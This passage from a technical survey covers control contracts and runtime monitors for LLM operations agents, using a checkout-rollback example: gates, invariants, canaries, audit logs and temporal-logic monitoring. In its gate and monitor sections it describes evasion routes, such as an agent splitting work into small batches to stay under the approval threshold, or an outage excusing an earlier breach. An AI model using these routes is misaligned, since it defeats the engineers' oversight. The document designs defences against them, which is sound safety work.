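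A stop rule can do damage if it fires halfway through a change. If the time budget runs out when eight machines are back on version 211 and ten are still on 212, halting leaves the checkout half repaired, with nobody watching it. The contract should therefore give recovery its own reserve of time and calls, and the deployment software should carry out the recovery without the model. A warning before the limit also helps. Ye and Tan suggest tracking whichever resource is closest to exhaustion, and give 80 per cent as an example of a warning level. An agent that has used 9 of 12 calls and 8 of 10 minutes would then start writing its handover.

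### Gates

The gate makes the final decision on each action that would change the system. Bilal and colleagues combine three checks:

$$g_k(\Delta) = p(\Delta) \cdot v(\Delta) \cdot r_k(\Delta).$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the change $\Delta$ passes the policy check, $v$ is 1 if it preserves the invariants, and $r_k$ is 1 if its risk score is at most $\theta_k$, the limit for the level. Each is 0 otherwise. The gate returns 1, and the change may go ahead, only if all three checks succeed, so a low risk score can't compensate for a failed policy check. A later version also checks the origin and consistency of the evidence, because a perfect gate can still approve the wrong change if someone has falsified the metrics.

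The policy check covers rules about permission, such as whether changes are banned before the holiday, whether version 211 is still an approved release, and whether someone else is deploying to the checkout right now. These rules must be in software, not just in the prompt.

The invariants describe the running system. For networks, Bilal and colleagues define four, using $\text{Path}_x(s,c)$ for the route that traffic of class $c$ takes from a source $s$ when the network is in state $x$:

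| Invariant | Definition | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | $\text{Path}_x(s,c)$ ends at the target $t$ without a drop or a loop | The checkout can reach the payment provider |
| Isolation | Traffic of class $c$ from $s$ does not reach $t$ | The office guest network can't reach the customer database |
| Waypoint | Traffic reaches $t$ and passes through $w$ | Orders from the internet go through the firewall |
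| No loops | $\text{Path}_x(s,c)$ contains no node twice | No two routers send orders back and forth |

Programs that check such properties existed before language-model agents. Batfish uses proposed configuration files to work out how a network would forward traffic, and VeriFlow sits between a network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules. Teams still have to choose the right definition of each property. The waypoint invariant above requires delivery, so it fails if the firewall breaks and all traffic stops, even though no traffic bypassed it. A team that only wants to prevent a bypass should write "if traffic reaches $t$, it passed through $w$", and state reachability separately.

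An instruction can also be so vague that checking invariants won't reveal a mistake. For example, an engineer might ask the agent to block one partner's traffic when an existing rule allows part of it. Two configurations may then pass every check but treat the overlapping traffic differently. Bilal and colleagues require the agent to ask, rather than choose a default, when two candidate changes both pass but send some traffic along different paths.

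For services, they propose four conditions on a candidate action $a$:

| Condition | Definition | Illustrative limit for the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | $\Pr[L_{p99}(s_{t+1}) \le L_{\max}] \ge 1 - \epsilon$ | 99th percentile at most 300 ms |
| Error budget | $B_{\text{err}}(t+1) \ge B_{\min}$ | At least 10 per cent of the month's allowance left |
| Affected users | $N_{\text{affected}}(a) \le \beta_{\max}$ | At most 5 per cent of customers in a first trial |
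| Dependencies | Every critical service stays reachable | Payment, stock and the customer database |

An error budget is the amount of failure that the service-level objective permits. For the checkout, this is 1 per cent of requests, or about 864,000 slow answers in a 30-day month. The latency condition includes a probability because nobody knows in advance what the response time will be after a change. Bilal and colleagues want anyone using the condition to define how far ahead they are forecasting and how they estimate the probability, and they prefer fixed limits where possible.

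Applied literally, the latency condition would have blocked the right repair in the checkout incident. After the agent rolls back one machine, 17 others still run version 212, and the service's 99th-percentile latency is still far above 300 milliseconds. The canary therefore fails the condition, although it is the kind of cautious step the contract is meant to encourage. Likewise, no repair could pass the error budget condition once the month's budget is used up. If a condition is already violated, the contract should require that the action not make the violation worse and that the canary machine itself meet the objective. It can keep the absolute limit for conditions that still hold.

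The last check is the risk score from the previous section, with the same illustrative weights (0.5 for blast, 0.2 for novelty and 0.3 for missing test coverage) and the same limit of 0.3. For the checkout, let blast be the share of machines the change affects. Rolling back all 18 machines has a blast of 0.9. The team has done it often, so novelty is 0.1, and tests cover most of what it touches, so coverage is 0.8. The score is

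$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.53,$$

which is above the limit, so an engineer has to approve. A single machine has a blast of 0.05 and scores 0.105.

The agent could avoid the approval by dividing the work. A batch of eight machines has a blast of 0.4 and scores 0.28, so it passes. Two batches of eight and one of two would change all 18 machines without approval. This need not be deliberate, as the model may have learned that smaller requests succeed. To prevent it, the gate should score the whole plan or count every machine the agent has changed since the incident began.

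Gates fail in less obvious ways when they rely on the model for their inputs. If the agent supplies the number of affected machines, a mistaken agent will also be mistaken about the risk, so the gate should look the number up in the deployment system. A gate that has never refused anything may be guarding against changes the agent never proposes, so the team should submit a few forbidden changes to check that the gate refuses them.

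### Keeping the conditions true during a change

A change can start from a safe state, end in a safe state and cause an outage in between. Suppose routers A and B carry orders to the checkout. A sends orders to B, which delivers them. The team wants to reverse this so that B sends orders to A, which delivers them. Neither arrangement has a loop. But if B changes first, each router sends orders to the other, and no order arrives. If A changes first, both routers briefly deliver orders directly, so every order still arrives.

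A gate that checks only the final configuration would approve either order. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the invariants to hold in every state $x_t$ from the start of the rollout to its end:

$$\forall t \in [0, T]: \mathcal{I}(x_t) = 1.$$

Services have their own unsafe intermediate states. Suppose each machine is out of service for a minute while it changes version, and the afternoon's traffic needs at least 12 machines. Rolling back 17 of the 20 machines at once would leave three running, and a shop that had only been slow would go down. At most eight machines can therefore be rolled back at a time. `roll_back` itself should enforce this limit, so that a single call for 17 machines runs in batches of eight, eight and one.

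The two versions also run side by side for some minutes. If version 212 stores orders in a new format that version 211 can't read, customers may lose their baskets as they move between machines, and the problem gets worse as the rollback proceeds. The contract should make compatibility a precondition of the change. These requirements concern the order of events, and the next section turns them into formulas that a program can evaluate.

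### Rollout, rollback and audit

A rollout clause specifies the canary's size, how long it runs, what triggers its reversal and how quickly the reversal must finish. A minimum time alone doesn't ensure enough requests to judge the canary. On a normal afternoon, one checkout machine answers about 500 requests in five minutes, so its 99th-percentile latency depends on the slowest five. At night, with a tenth of the traffic, it answers about 50, and one slow request could decide the result. The clause could require at least five minutes and at least 500 requests. One machine would need 50 minutes to meet that requirement at night, so the night contract needs more machines in the canary.

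The team can estimate the harm done while the agent waits for a canary to finish. Suppose 6 per cent of requests on version 212 are slow. During a five-minute canary, 17 of the 20 machines still run that version, so about 510 customers get a slow answer. This uses less than a tenth of one per cent of the month's error budget, which is worth accepting to reduce the risk of changing 18 machines for the wrong reason. If version 212 were rejecting every order, about 8,500 orders would fail in those five minutes, and the team might accept a one-minute canary instead.

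The trigger has to be a number that the deployment software can read. For the checkout, the software could undo the canary if more than 1 per cent of requests fail, if the 99th percentile is still above 300 milliseconds at the end of the trial, or if metrics stop arriving for 30 seconds. Teams often forget the rule for missing metrics, and without it a broken monitor looks like a healthy machine. A very sensitive trigger will undo good changes, so Bilal and colleagues suggest testing it on both healthy and harmful canaries. Their example test sets a recovery deadline of 60 seconds.

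When the change is itself a rollback, "return to the last known good state" is ambiguous. If version 211 misbehaves on the canary machine, the machine could go back to version 212, which is slow, or to version 210. The contract should name the state to return to. Version 212 is the better choice here because it at least answers requests, and an engineer is about to take over anyway.

Bilal and colleagues propose a chain of hashes to protect the audit record against tampering. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. Somebody who controls the entire log could recompute all the hashes, so the latest one should also go to a system that the operations team can't edit. The software should write each entry before the action takes place,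 and refuse the action if it can't write the entry, because otherwise an action that brings the system down may be missing from the log.

For changes that need approval, Bilal and colleagues replace the chat transcript with a bundle of six items,

$$(\Delta,\ \text{Pre},\ \text{Checks},\ \text{Canary},\ \text{Rollback},\ \text{Ptrs}(\sigma)).$$

At step 5 of the checkout trace, the engineer might see this:

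| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Change ($\Delta$) | Checkout from version 212 to 211 on 18 machines |
| Preconditions | Version 211 is in storage and can read orders from version 212; nobody else is deploying |
| Checks | Policy and service conditions passed; risk 0.53, above the limit of 0.3 |
| Canary | One machine, at least five minutes and 500 requests, then batches of at most eight |
| Rollback | Return to version 212 within two minutes if errors exceed 1 per cent, the canary stays slow or metrics stop |
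| Pointers to the trace | Step 2 (comparison of versions), step 3 (database) |

The approval should apply to this bundle only. If the agent changes the list of machines afterwards, or a colleague starts another deployment, the approval lapses. The record should also show whether the engineer accepted, modified, rejected or overrode the proposal. If engineers modify most proposals in the same way, the contract probably lacks a clause. The bundle can't ensure that the engineer reads it, and a later section discusses this problem.

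### The checkout contract at all four levels

The table applies these choices to a checkout that becomes slow after a deployment. The 12 read calls and the 60-second deadline match figures in an example test by Bilal and colleagues. The other limits are invented.

| Part | Read-only copilot | Analyst | Planner-executor | Closed-loop controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: read | Search deployments, tickets and runbooks | The same, plus metrics, logs and request traces for the checkout, at most one hour of data per query | As analyst | As analyst, running continuously |
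| Tools: propose | None; suggests queries as text | Diagnosis report | Report and rollback plan | Flag change |
| Tools: execute | None | None | `roll_back` to version 211, checkout only | Turn listed feature flags off and on again |
| Required evidence | Source and time for every statement | Both versions compared over 1,000 requests each; database and traffic tested as rivals | As analyst, with metrics under two minutes old; proof that version 211 is in storage and can read current orders | As analyst, with metrics under two minutes old; metrics and request traces both place the delay in code behind the flag |
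| Gates | Remove secrets and customer data; reject statements without a source | The same; refuse every change | Policy, service conditions and evidence checks; engineer approves if the plan's risk exceeds 0.3 | The same checks; refuse if risk exceeds 0.15 |
| Rollout | None | None | One machine for at least five minutes and 500 requests, then batches of at most eight | 5 per cent of requests for at least five minutes and 500 requests, then all |
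| Rollback | None | None | Automatic return to version 212 within two minutes; watch for 30 minutes | Automatic return of the flag within 60 seconds; watch for 30 minutes |
| Audit | Trace and summary | Trace, report and rejected explanations | Signed change record, bundle and engineer's decision | Signed action log; weekly review of repeated actions |
| Budgets | 6 read calls, 30,000 tokens, 3 minutes | 12 read calls, 100,000 tokens, 10 minutes | 12 read calls, 150,000 tokens, 10 minutes to diagnose and 45 in all; separate reserve for recovery | 12 read calls, 100,000 tokens and one flag change per incident; two flag changes a day |
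| Stop and hand over | No reliable source found, or a limit reached | Two explanations still fit, or a limit reached | As analyst; also if the gate refuses twice or the canary fails | No listed flag explains the delay, the canary fails, or the fault returns within a day |

The closed-loop controller has the most authority in one sense, because it changes the shop without asking anyone. But it can do less than the planner-executor, because it can only turn certain flags off and on. If version 212 is slow for a reason unrelated to those flags, the controller has to wake the engineer. The daily limit on flag changes guards against a fault that no single trace would reveal. An agent that switches the same flag off every morning may satisfy its contract each time while nobody repairs the code.

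Before relying on these limits, the team could test them against records of earlier incidents in which a deployment slowed the checkout. If engineers usually needed 15 queries to find the cause, a limit of 12 would make the agent hand over most of the time. If some causes were visible only in data from the previous day, limiting queries to a one-hour window of data would hide those causes from the agent.

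## Turning the clauses into conditions a program can check

The checkout contract is still a table of sentences. Engineers can read them, but a program can't evaluate them until someone defines what in the trace makes each one true or false. Bilal and colleagues give the general form of that evaluation. A trace $\sigma$ satisfies $C_k$ when

$$
\begin{aligned}
& \text{Evidence}(\sigma) \supseteq R_k \;\wedge\; \text{Budget}(\sigma) \le B_k \\
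& \wedge\; \forall a \in \sigma \cap T_k^{\text{execute}} :\ g_k(a, E, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) = 1 \\
& \wedge\; \text{Rollout}(\sigma),\ \text{Rollback}(\sigma),\ \text{Audit}(\sigma) \text{ satisfy } U_k .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\text{Evidence}(\sigma)$ is the set of evidence in the trace $\sigma$, $E$ is the evidence that gate $g_k$ receives, $\Pi$ is the policy, and $\mathcal{I}$ the invariants.

### Evidence that arrives too late

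$\text{Evidence}(\sigma)$ is a set, so it does not record whether the agent obtained an item before or after it acted. An agent might roll the checkout back to version 211 and only afterwards look up how the two versions had performed, perhaps to complete its report. The set would then contain the same items as in a run that compared the versions first. The evidence condition would therefore give the same result for both runs, and only the gate can distinguish them.

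In Bilal and colleagues' pseudocode for a live run, the gate receives only the evidence gathered so far, so a correct gate would refuse the early rollback. The satisfaction formula doesn't have this restriction, because its $E$ has no time index and the survey defines $E$ as the full list of calls and results. An auditor who evaluates the formula weeks later could give the gate the whole record, including the late comparison, and get a 1 for a change that the gate should have refused.

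One repair is to require $g_k(c_i, \sigma_{<i}, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) = 1$ for every executed call, where $\sigma_{<i}$ is the part of the trace before call $i$. The order of events would still depend entirely on the gate's code, where a defect could remove the requirement unnoticed. Stating the order as a separate clause is safer.

The evidence condition can also be too strict. If the log store is down and the agent therefore hands over without a diagnosis, it has met its obligations. But its trace lacks the required comparison, so the run violates the formula.

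### Putting events in order

Both problems disappear if the clause reads "no rollback until the comparison exists". Linear temporal logic can express this. Amir Pnueli introduced the logic in 1977 for infinite sequences of events, and Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi restricted it to finite ones in 2013. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | When it is true at a position in the trace |
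|---|---|
| next $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the following position |
| eventually $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later position |
| always $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later position |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every position before that |

(Textbooks write them X, F, G and U.) Let $r$ mean that the agent calls `roll_back`, and let $c$ mean that a comparison has returned at least 1,000 requests for each version. The clause is

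$$(\neg r \ \text{until}\ c)\ \vee\ \text{always}\ \neg r.$$

The second half is necessary because "until" requires $c$ to happen at some point. Without it, an agent that never compared the versions and never rolled anything back would violate the clause. The two conditions agree on the first of these short traces but not on the other two:

| Trace | Evidence condition | Temporal clause |
|---|---|---|
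| Compare, roll back | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Roll back, compare | Satisfied | Violated |
| Log search fails, hand over | Violated | Satisfied |

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses this logic in ContrAgent, a monitor for the tool calls of language-model agents. ContrAgent's formulas contain only tests that a program can compute from a call, its result and some running counters. One test checks whether the agent calls a given tool, and another checks whether the tool's result matches a pattern. The checkout clause needs the second test because a comparison that timed out would still pass the first.

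Even then, the clause lets a comparison from 14:15 justify a rollback at 14:25, or a second rollback the next morning. ContrAgent's tests include the time since an event, which the team can use to limit the age of the metrics. Some other checkout clauses look like this:

| Clause | Formula |
|---|---|
| At most 12 read calls | always (reads ≤ 12) |
| Metrics under two minutes old at every rollback | always ($r$ → age < 120 seconds) |
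| No further batch until the canary has passed | ($\neg$batch until passed) ∨ always $\neg$batch |
| No further batch after a failed canary | always (failed → always $\neg$batch) |
| After a failed canary, return to version 212 | always (failed → eventually returned) |

In ContrAgent, each position in the trace is one action by the agent, so "always" means at every action, whereas the rule for invariants requires them to hold at every moment of a change. If the agent makes a single call for 17 machines and the tool works through them in batches, the trace contains one entry for the whole operation. The monitor would evaluate a formula such as "at most eight machines are out of service" only once, however many machines were down during the operation. To check an invariant throughout a change, the monitor also needs events from the deployment software, such as a machine leaving or rejoining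 service.

### Separating the agent's duties from its surroundings

An operations agent depends on services it doesn't control, and $C_k$ has no separate place for what those services must provide. Assume-guarantee contracts do. Such a contract consists of an assumption $A$ about the surroundings and a guarantee $G$ by the component, each of them a set of traces. ($G$ without a subscript is the guarantee, while $G_k$ is still the set of gates.) Xiao and colleagues take the following definitions from *Contracts for System Design*, a 2018 work by Benveniste and colleagues, where $\overline{A}$ is the set of traces that break the assumption:

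- An agent implements the contract if every trace it can produce lies in $G \cup \overline{A}$. In each run, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.
- The contract is consistent if $G \cup \overline{A} \neq \emptyset$, which means that some agent could implement it.
- The contract is compatible if $A \neq \emptyset$, which means that some surroundings could meet the assumption.

Consistency is a weak test. If even one trace violates the assumption, $\overline{A}$ is nonempty, so the contract is consistent even if no trace can satisfy its guarantee.

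In the checkout example, suppose the metrics service has a faulty clock. At 14:20 it returns figures from 14:10 stamped 14:20. The agent checks the stamp, obtains approval and rolls back. Under $C_k$, an auditor who discovers the fault can only conclude that the trace violates $R_k$, because the agent justified a change with metrics that were ten minutes old.

The team can instead write the clause as an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is that the metrics service stamps each figure with the time of measurement. The guarantee is that the agent acts only on figures whose stamp is under two minutes old. The agent met its guarantee, so the fault lies with the people who run the metrics service. Retraining the agent or rewriting its prompt would not have fixed the problem.

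ContrAgent enforces this separation by distinguishing tests that depend on the agent's actions from tests that depend on its surroundings, such as tool results and permissions. Only tests on the surroundings may appear in an assumption. The separation isn't perfect, because an agent that floods the metrics service with queries can cause the failure that excuses it. An assumption is also useful only if something in the record can show that it was false. For the faulty clock, a comparison with the deployment system's clock could show this.

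A greater danger is that, by the definition of an implementation, any behavior satisfies the contract once its assumption fails. If the whole checkout contract assumed working metrics, an agent that rolled back 18 machines at once during a metrics outage would satisfy it. The team should attach the telemetry assumption only to clauses that depend on it, and make the gates, the canary and the budgets unconditional. The contract should also guarantee that the agent stops when metrics are missing.

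Other contracts for agents cover the agent's surroundings through preconditions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) includes a part on context and preconditions that covers the caller's authority, the session state and the required evidence sources. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines preconditions as statements that must hold before the agent begins. Such a check would establish that the metrics service was working when the agent started at 14:12, but would miss a failure at 14:20.

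### Whether one level's contract covers another's

A team that has watched an agent satisfy the analyst's contract for six months will want to know what this proves about the planner-executor's contract. Contract theory has a relation for such questions. A contract $C' = (A', G')$ refines $C = (A, G)$ if

$$A \subseteq A' \quad\text{and}\quad G' \cup \overline{A'} \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}.$$

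To refine $C$, a contract $C'$ must accept every environment that $C$ accepts and forbid every trace that $C$ forbids. Every agent that implements $C'$ then also implements $C$, so evidence that an agent implements $C'$ is also evidence that it implements $C$.

None of the works cited here compares contracts across autonomy levels, so the following derivation is original. It uses only the definition of refinement, the satisfaction formula with a condition added for the tool list, and the checkout clauses. For simplicity, neither contract makes any assumptions about its environment. One contract then refines the other exactly when every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so a single counterexample rules out refinement.

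- In trace $\sigma_1$, the agent meets every clause of the planner-executor's contract and, with the engineer's approval, rolls the checkout back to version 211. The trace violates the analyst's contract, which allows no execute tools. The planner-executor's contract therefore doesn't refine the analyst's.
- In trace $\sigma_2$, the agent compares the versions, rules out the database and a surge in traffic, reports version 212 as the cause and stops. The trace satisfies the analyst's contract. It violates the planner-executor's, because it contains no proof that version 211 is in storage and can read current orders. The analyst's contract therefore doesn't refine the planner-executor's.

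Without the added tool condition, the rollback in $\sigma_1$ would pass, because the formula's gate condition covers only actions from the permitted execute set, which is empty for an analyst. The result for $\sigma_2$ doesn't depend on the invented checkout limits, because Bilal and colleagues' own list for the planner-executor requires a proposed change, a risk estimate and rollback evidence, none of which a plain diagnosis would include.

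The result for $\sigma_2$ depends on the evidence condition being unconditional. If the team replaces it with the temporal clause, and makes the rollout and audit duties apply only when there is a change, $\sigma_2$ satisfies the planner-executor's contract, but only because the agent never tried to change anything. A thousand such diagnoses would all satisfy the contract, although the agent had never reached a gate, run a canary or reversed a change. A team that uses conditional clauses should therefore also report how many runs each clause applied to.

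Realistic assumptions make refinement even harder. A planner-executor needs a stored copy of version 211 and a working deployment tool, while an analyst can do its job without either. So the planner-executor's contract would rule out some environments that the analyst's contract allows.

Some earlier evidence may still be useful at the new level. Both contracts require a comparison over 1,000 requests for each version, so six months of analyst runs show how reliably the agent makes that comparison. Only observation, not logic, can show whether it will stay as reliable once it also has a rollback tool.

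### From a formula to a monitor

ContrAgent relies on a standard result that every finite-trace formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states that reads one event at a time. The clause "no rollback until the comparison exists" needs three states:

| Current state | Comparison succeeds | Agent calls `roll_back` | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
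| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor starts in "waiting", and the trace satisfies the clause if it ends in "waiting" or "cleared". The automaton needs to store only its current state, however long the trace gets. The monitor keeps numbers such as the count of read calls in separate counters and passes the automaton only the result of a check such as "is the count at most 12?". Each contract has one automaton for its assumption and another for its guarantee.

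An unfinished trace needs more than two verdicts, because later events may change the answer. Xiao and colleagues use four:

| Verdict so far | Meaning | Checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | No later event can break the formula | The comparison preceded any rollback |
| Permanently violated | No later event can repair it | The rollback came first |
| Currently satisfied | It holds if the run stops now, but could still fail | Nine read calls of 12 used |
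| Currently violated | It fails if the run stops now, but could still succeed | The canary failed and version 212 isn't back yet |

ContrAgent combines the verdicts on the assumption and the guarantee into one of three values. The contract is IDLE if the trace has permanently violated the assumption, FAIL if it has permanently violated the guarantee but not the assumption, and ACTIVE in every other case. The agent may still have duties to complete while the contract is ACTIVE. When the session ends, the verdicts are final, so the contract becomes FAIL if the assumption holds but the guarantee doesn't.

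Under these definitions, a later outage can excuse an earlier breach. Suppose the order clause assumes that metrics work throughout the run. At 14:20 an unguarded agent rolls back without a comparison, and the clause's value becomes FAIL. At 14:35 the metrics service goes down, which permanently violates the assumption, so the value changes to IDLE and stays there. A live monitor would have blocked the rollback at 14:20, but an auditor who looks only at the final verdict would miss the breach. The team should keep the first FAIL in the record or leave the metrics assumption out of the order clause.

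#### Why "never" and "eventually" need different checks

A monitor can enforce a "never" clause in advance because every violation occurs at a specific event, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The monitor evaluates a proposed call before the tool runs and refuses it if it would move the automaton into "violated". Logicians call such clauses safety properties. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if the assumption held, the final verdict on a safety property is FAIL exactly when the verdict on some unfinished part of the trace was FAIL. The team can therefore use the same clause to block calls during the run and to test the record afterwards.

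No single call violates an "eventually" clause, so the monitor has no call to refuse. After a failed canary, the agent might search a log, write a note and search again, and at each point it could still return to version 212 with its next call. ContrAgent reminds the agent of pending duties at the end of the session and counts any still unmet as failures. By then a slow or broken version may have been running for half an hour.

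A stricter clause requires the return to be the agent's next action. ContrAgent then rejects any other action the agent proposes, although it can't force the agent to propose anything. A deadline is better still for operations, because "within two minutes" turns the duty into a safety property with a definite moment of violation. A gate can't stop the deadline from passing, so the deployment software should carry out the return itself when the time is nearly up. The monitor also needs a regular clock event in its input, because it would otherwise have nothing to evaluate when an agent goes silent.

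The way ContrAgent checks formulas affects gates. Instead of building the full automata, it keeps the part of each formula still to be satisfied, simplifies it after every event, and reports a violation when the remainder simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues point out that such a report is always correct but can come after the violation became inevitable. For instance, a guarantee might require a return to version 212 after a failed canary and also ban version 212 for the rest of the day. The failed canary makes a violation inevitable, but the monitor may not report it until later. Such contradictions should be removed before the agent runs.

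### Clauses that match one call with another

The order clause treats "a comparison exists" as a single yes-or-no test. If an agent working on two slow services compares versions of the payment service and then rolls back the checkout service, a carelessly written test will pass even though the comparison was for a different service.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write specifications that can refer to the arguments and results of individual calls. Their example comes from an airline, where an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. In the same form, the checkout clause becomes

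$$\forall c : \text{roll\_back}.\ \exists c' : \text{compare}.\quad c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{service} = c.\text{service} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{old} = c.\text{target} \;\wedge\; c'.n \ge 1000.$$

For every rollback, there must be an earlier comparison ($\prec$ means "happened before") of two versions of the same service. The comparison must include at least 1,000 requests for each version, and the older version must be the one the agent wants to restore. This condition is a first-order formula because "for every" and "there is" range over the calls in the trace. ContrAgent can check part of it by storing a value, such as the service's name, and comparing later arguments with it. A single stored name wouldn't be enough for an agent that switches between two services.

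Soteria can also restrict where a value comes from. In the airline example, the refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation. For the checkout, the list of machines in a rollback should derive from the deployment system, so an attacker can't supply it through a ticket. Checking this requires a trace that records which inputs contributed to each value.

Like ContrAgent, Soteria evaluates "never" clauses before each call and "eventually" clauses when the task is complete. It also has the agent write a plan before the run and uses a program verifier to check every path through the plan. If the canary fails on one path and nothing returns the machine to version 212, the verifier can reject the plan for violating an "eventually" clause before the agent touches a machine. The agent may still depart from its plan, so the check at the end is still necessary.

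The proof about a plan also depends on descriptions of the tools. Each description gives a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result, and He and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the real tool behaves as described. If `roll_back` is described as leaving version 211 running but only starts the installation, the proof doesn't apply to the real tool. Soteria halts the run when a result contradicts the postcondition, but a tool that wrongly reports success would still pass this check.

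### Clauses that hold with a stated probability

ContrAgent and Soteria evaluate a single trace, whereas Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts evaluates an agent across many sessions. Each contract consists of preconditions, invariants on states, governance rules on actions, and a recovery mechanism. Invariants and governance rules are either hard or soft. Violating a hard constraint once breaches the contract, but the agent may briefly violate a soft constraint if it recovers.

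At each step $t$ of a session with $T$ steps, $\text{hard}(t)$ is the share of hard constraints that hold and $\text{soft}(t)$ the share of soft ones. The agent satisfies the contract with parameters $(p, \delta, k)$ if both of these hold, given that the preconditions $P$ were true in the starting state $s_0$:

$$\Pr\big[\text{hard}(t) = 1 \text{ for all } t \le T \,\big|\, P(s_0)\big] \ge p,$$

$$\Pr\big[\text{whenever } \text{soft}(t) < 1 - \delta,\ \text{soft}(t') \ge 1 - \delta \text{ for some } t' \in \{t, \dots, \min(t+k, T)\} \,\big|\, P(s_0)\big] \ge p.$$

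Here $k$ is a number of steps and is unrelated to the autonomy level. With ten soft constraints, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two at step 8, at least one of them must hold again by step 11. Breaking too many in the last step always counts against the agent, because it has no steps left to recover.

The agent may break all ten soft constraints at once, provided it recovers within $k$ steps, so $\delta$ does not limit how badly it may behave. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) corrects some descriptions of the framework that treat $\delta$ as such a limit. A checkout team could therefore make a rule about progress notes soft, but never the rule that a canary comes first, because the agent can change every machine in three steps.

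Bhardwaj calculates that an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 has only a 37 per cent chance of complying throughout 100 steps. If it recovers from 95 per cent of its lapses, however, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of recovering from all of them. The 37 per cent figure assumes that lapses at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for a model that has misunderstood the incident. Recovery does not help with hard constraints. To reach $p = 0.99$ over 100 steps under the same assumption, the agent would need to meet them with a probability of about 0.9999 at each step.

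In this framework, each constraint is a test on the current state and action. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the evaluator as stateless because it can judge any turn without looking at earlier ones. It can check "no rollback until the comparison exists" only if the state includes the history of tool results, which the original definition of a state allows. Someone must then write the test that searches this history.

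| | ContrAgent | Soteria | Agent Behavioral Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a clause | Temporal formula over yes-or-no tests | First-order formula over calls, arguments and results | Test on the current state and action |
| Order of events | Built in | Built in | Only through a history stored in the state |
| Surroundings | Separate assumption for the whole run | Pre- and postconditions for each tool | Preconditions at the start |
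| Subject of the verdict | One trace | One trace | The agent, over many sessions |

The team could combine these approaches for the checkout, using temporal formulas for order and counts, and first-order formulas where evidence must match a particular change. It could then define $p$ as the probability that a run's trace satisfies all the formulas. This probability depends on both the agent and the incidents it meets, so a single trace can't establish it.

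### Who confirms that the formula is right

A monitor checks only the formula, which may not match what the team meant by the clause. Similarly, Bilal and colleagues argue that even a sound gate guarantees only the policies and invariants that someone has modelled. The translation from sentences to formulas therefore needs its own check. In current systems, a language model often writes the first draft of that translation.

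ContrAgent uses a model to turn a sentence into a formula with placeholders, and ordinary software then replaces the placeholders with tests from a fixed list. The system translates the result back into plain language for a person to review. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used formulas that people had inspected, and they leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

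He and colleagues also started from a model's draft, then went through each policy clause by clause to confirm that each rule on changes that a trace can show had at least one formula. The work took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They still found wrong and missing formulas while auditing their test results.

Back-translation can miss exactly the kind of mistake that matters here. Both of these formulas come back as "no rollback until the versions have been compared":

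$$\neg r \ \text{until}\ c \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\neg r \ \text{until}\ c) \vee \text{always}\ \neg r.$$

The shorter formula fails every agent that hands over without a comparison. An engineer who has never studied logic can see the difference in a trace where the log store is down and the agent stops. The team could prepare a few such traces for each clause, ask the engineer who wrote the clause to mark each one as acceptable or not, and then run the formula on them. The traces should include near misses, such as a comparison that timed out, a comparison of the wrong service, and a rollback one second before the result arrived. The team can also use the traces as regression tests when someone edits the contract.

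Someone responsible for the service should confirm each clause. A specialist in logic can tell whether a formula is well formed, but may not know that engineers at the company count a partial rollback as a rollback.

Some clauses have no adequate formula. A program can check that the agent named a rival explanation, but not whether that explanation was a serious one. For one benchmark, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 policy rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that needed facts from the database. A checkout team should list the clauses its monitor leaves out and name the person who checks each one. Otherwise, a clean report from the monitor will seem to cover the whole contract.

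#### Finding clauses that conflict

Clauses that are each correct on their own may be impossible to satisfy together. ContrAgent checks for such conflicts by testing whether any trace could meet every assumption and every guarantee in its library. If none exists, it searches for minimal unsatisfiable cores, sets of clauses that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. It ignores a core whose assumptions exclude each other, because those contracts never apply at the same time.

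The planner-executor's contract has a conflict of this kind. It requires the canary, a single machine, to answer at least 500 requests, which takes about 50 minutes at night, but the whole run must finish within 45 minutes. The agent therefore can't complete a rollback at night without violating its contract.

ContrAgent's test wouldn't find this conflict by itself, for two reasons. First, it adds simple relations between numbers, for example that a count can't be both at most 5 and above 7, but someone has to supply the number of requests a machine answers at night. Second, a trace in which the agent changes nothing satisfies this contract, as it does most contracts that consist mainly of "never" clauses, so the solver reports no conflict. The team should add the statement "eventually all 18 machines run version 211" and run the test again. With this statement and the night traffic included,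 the core would show that the team must enlarge the canary, accept fewer requests or allow more time.

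## Checking a single run, live and from its record

Software can test each call against the formulas before it takes effect, and an auditor can test the finished record weeks later.

### The procedure for a planner-executor

Bilal and colleagues give pseudocode for an agent that can change a system. They offer it as a norm, and none of the studies in their survey evaluated an implementation of it. Each round of the procedure has eight steps, and the last five repeat for every call in the plan:

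1. Stop rule: if one fires on the evidence, the hypotheses, the alert or the budget, the run ends and a person takes over or the change is undone.
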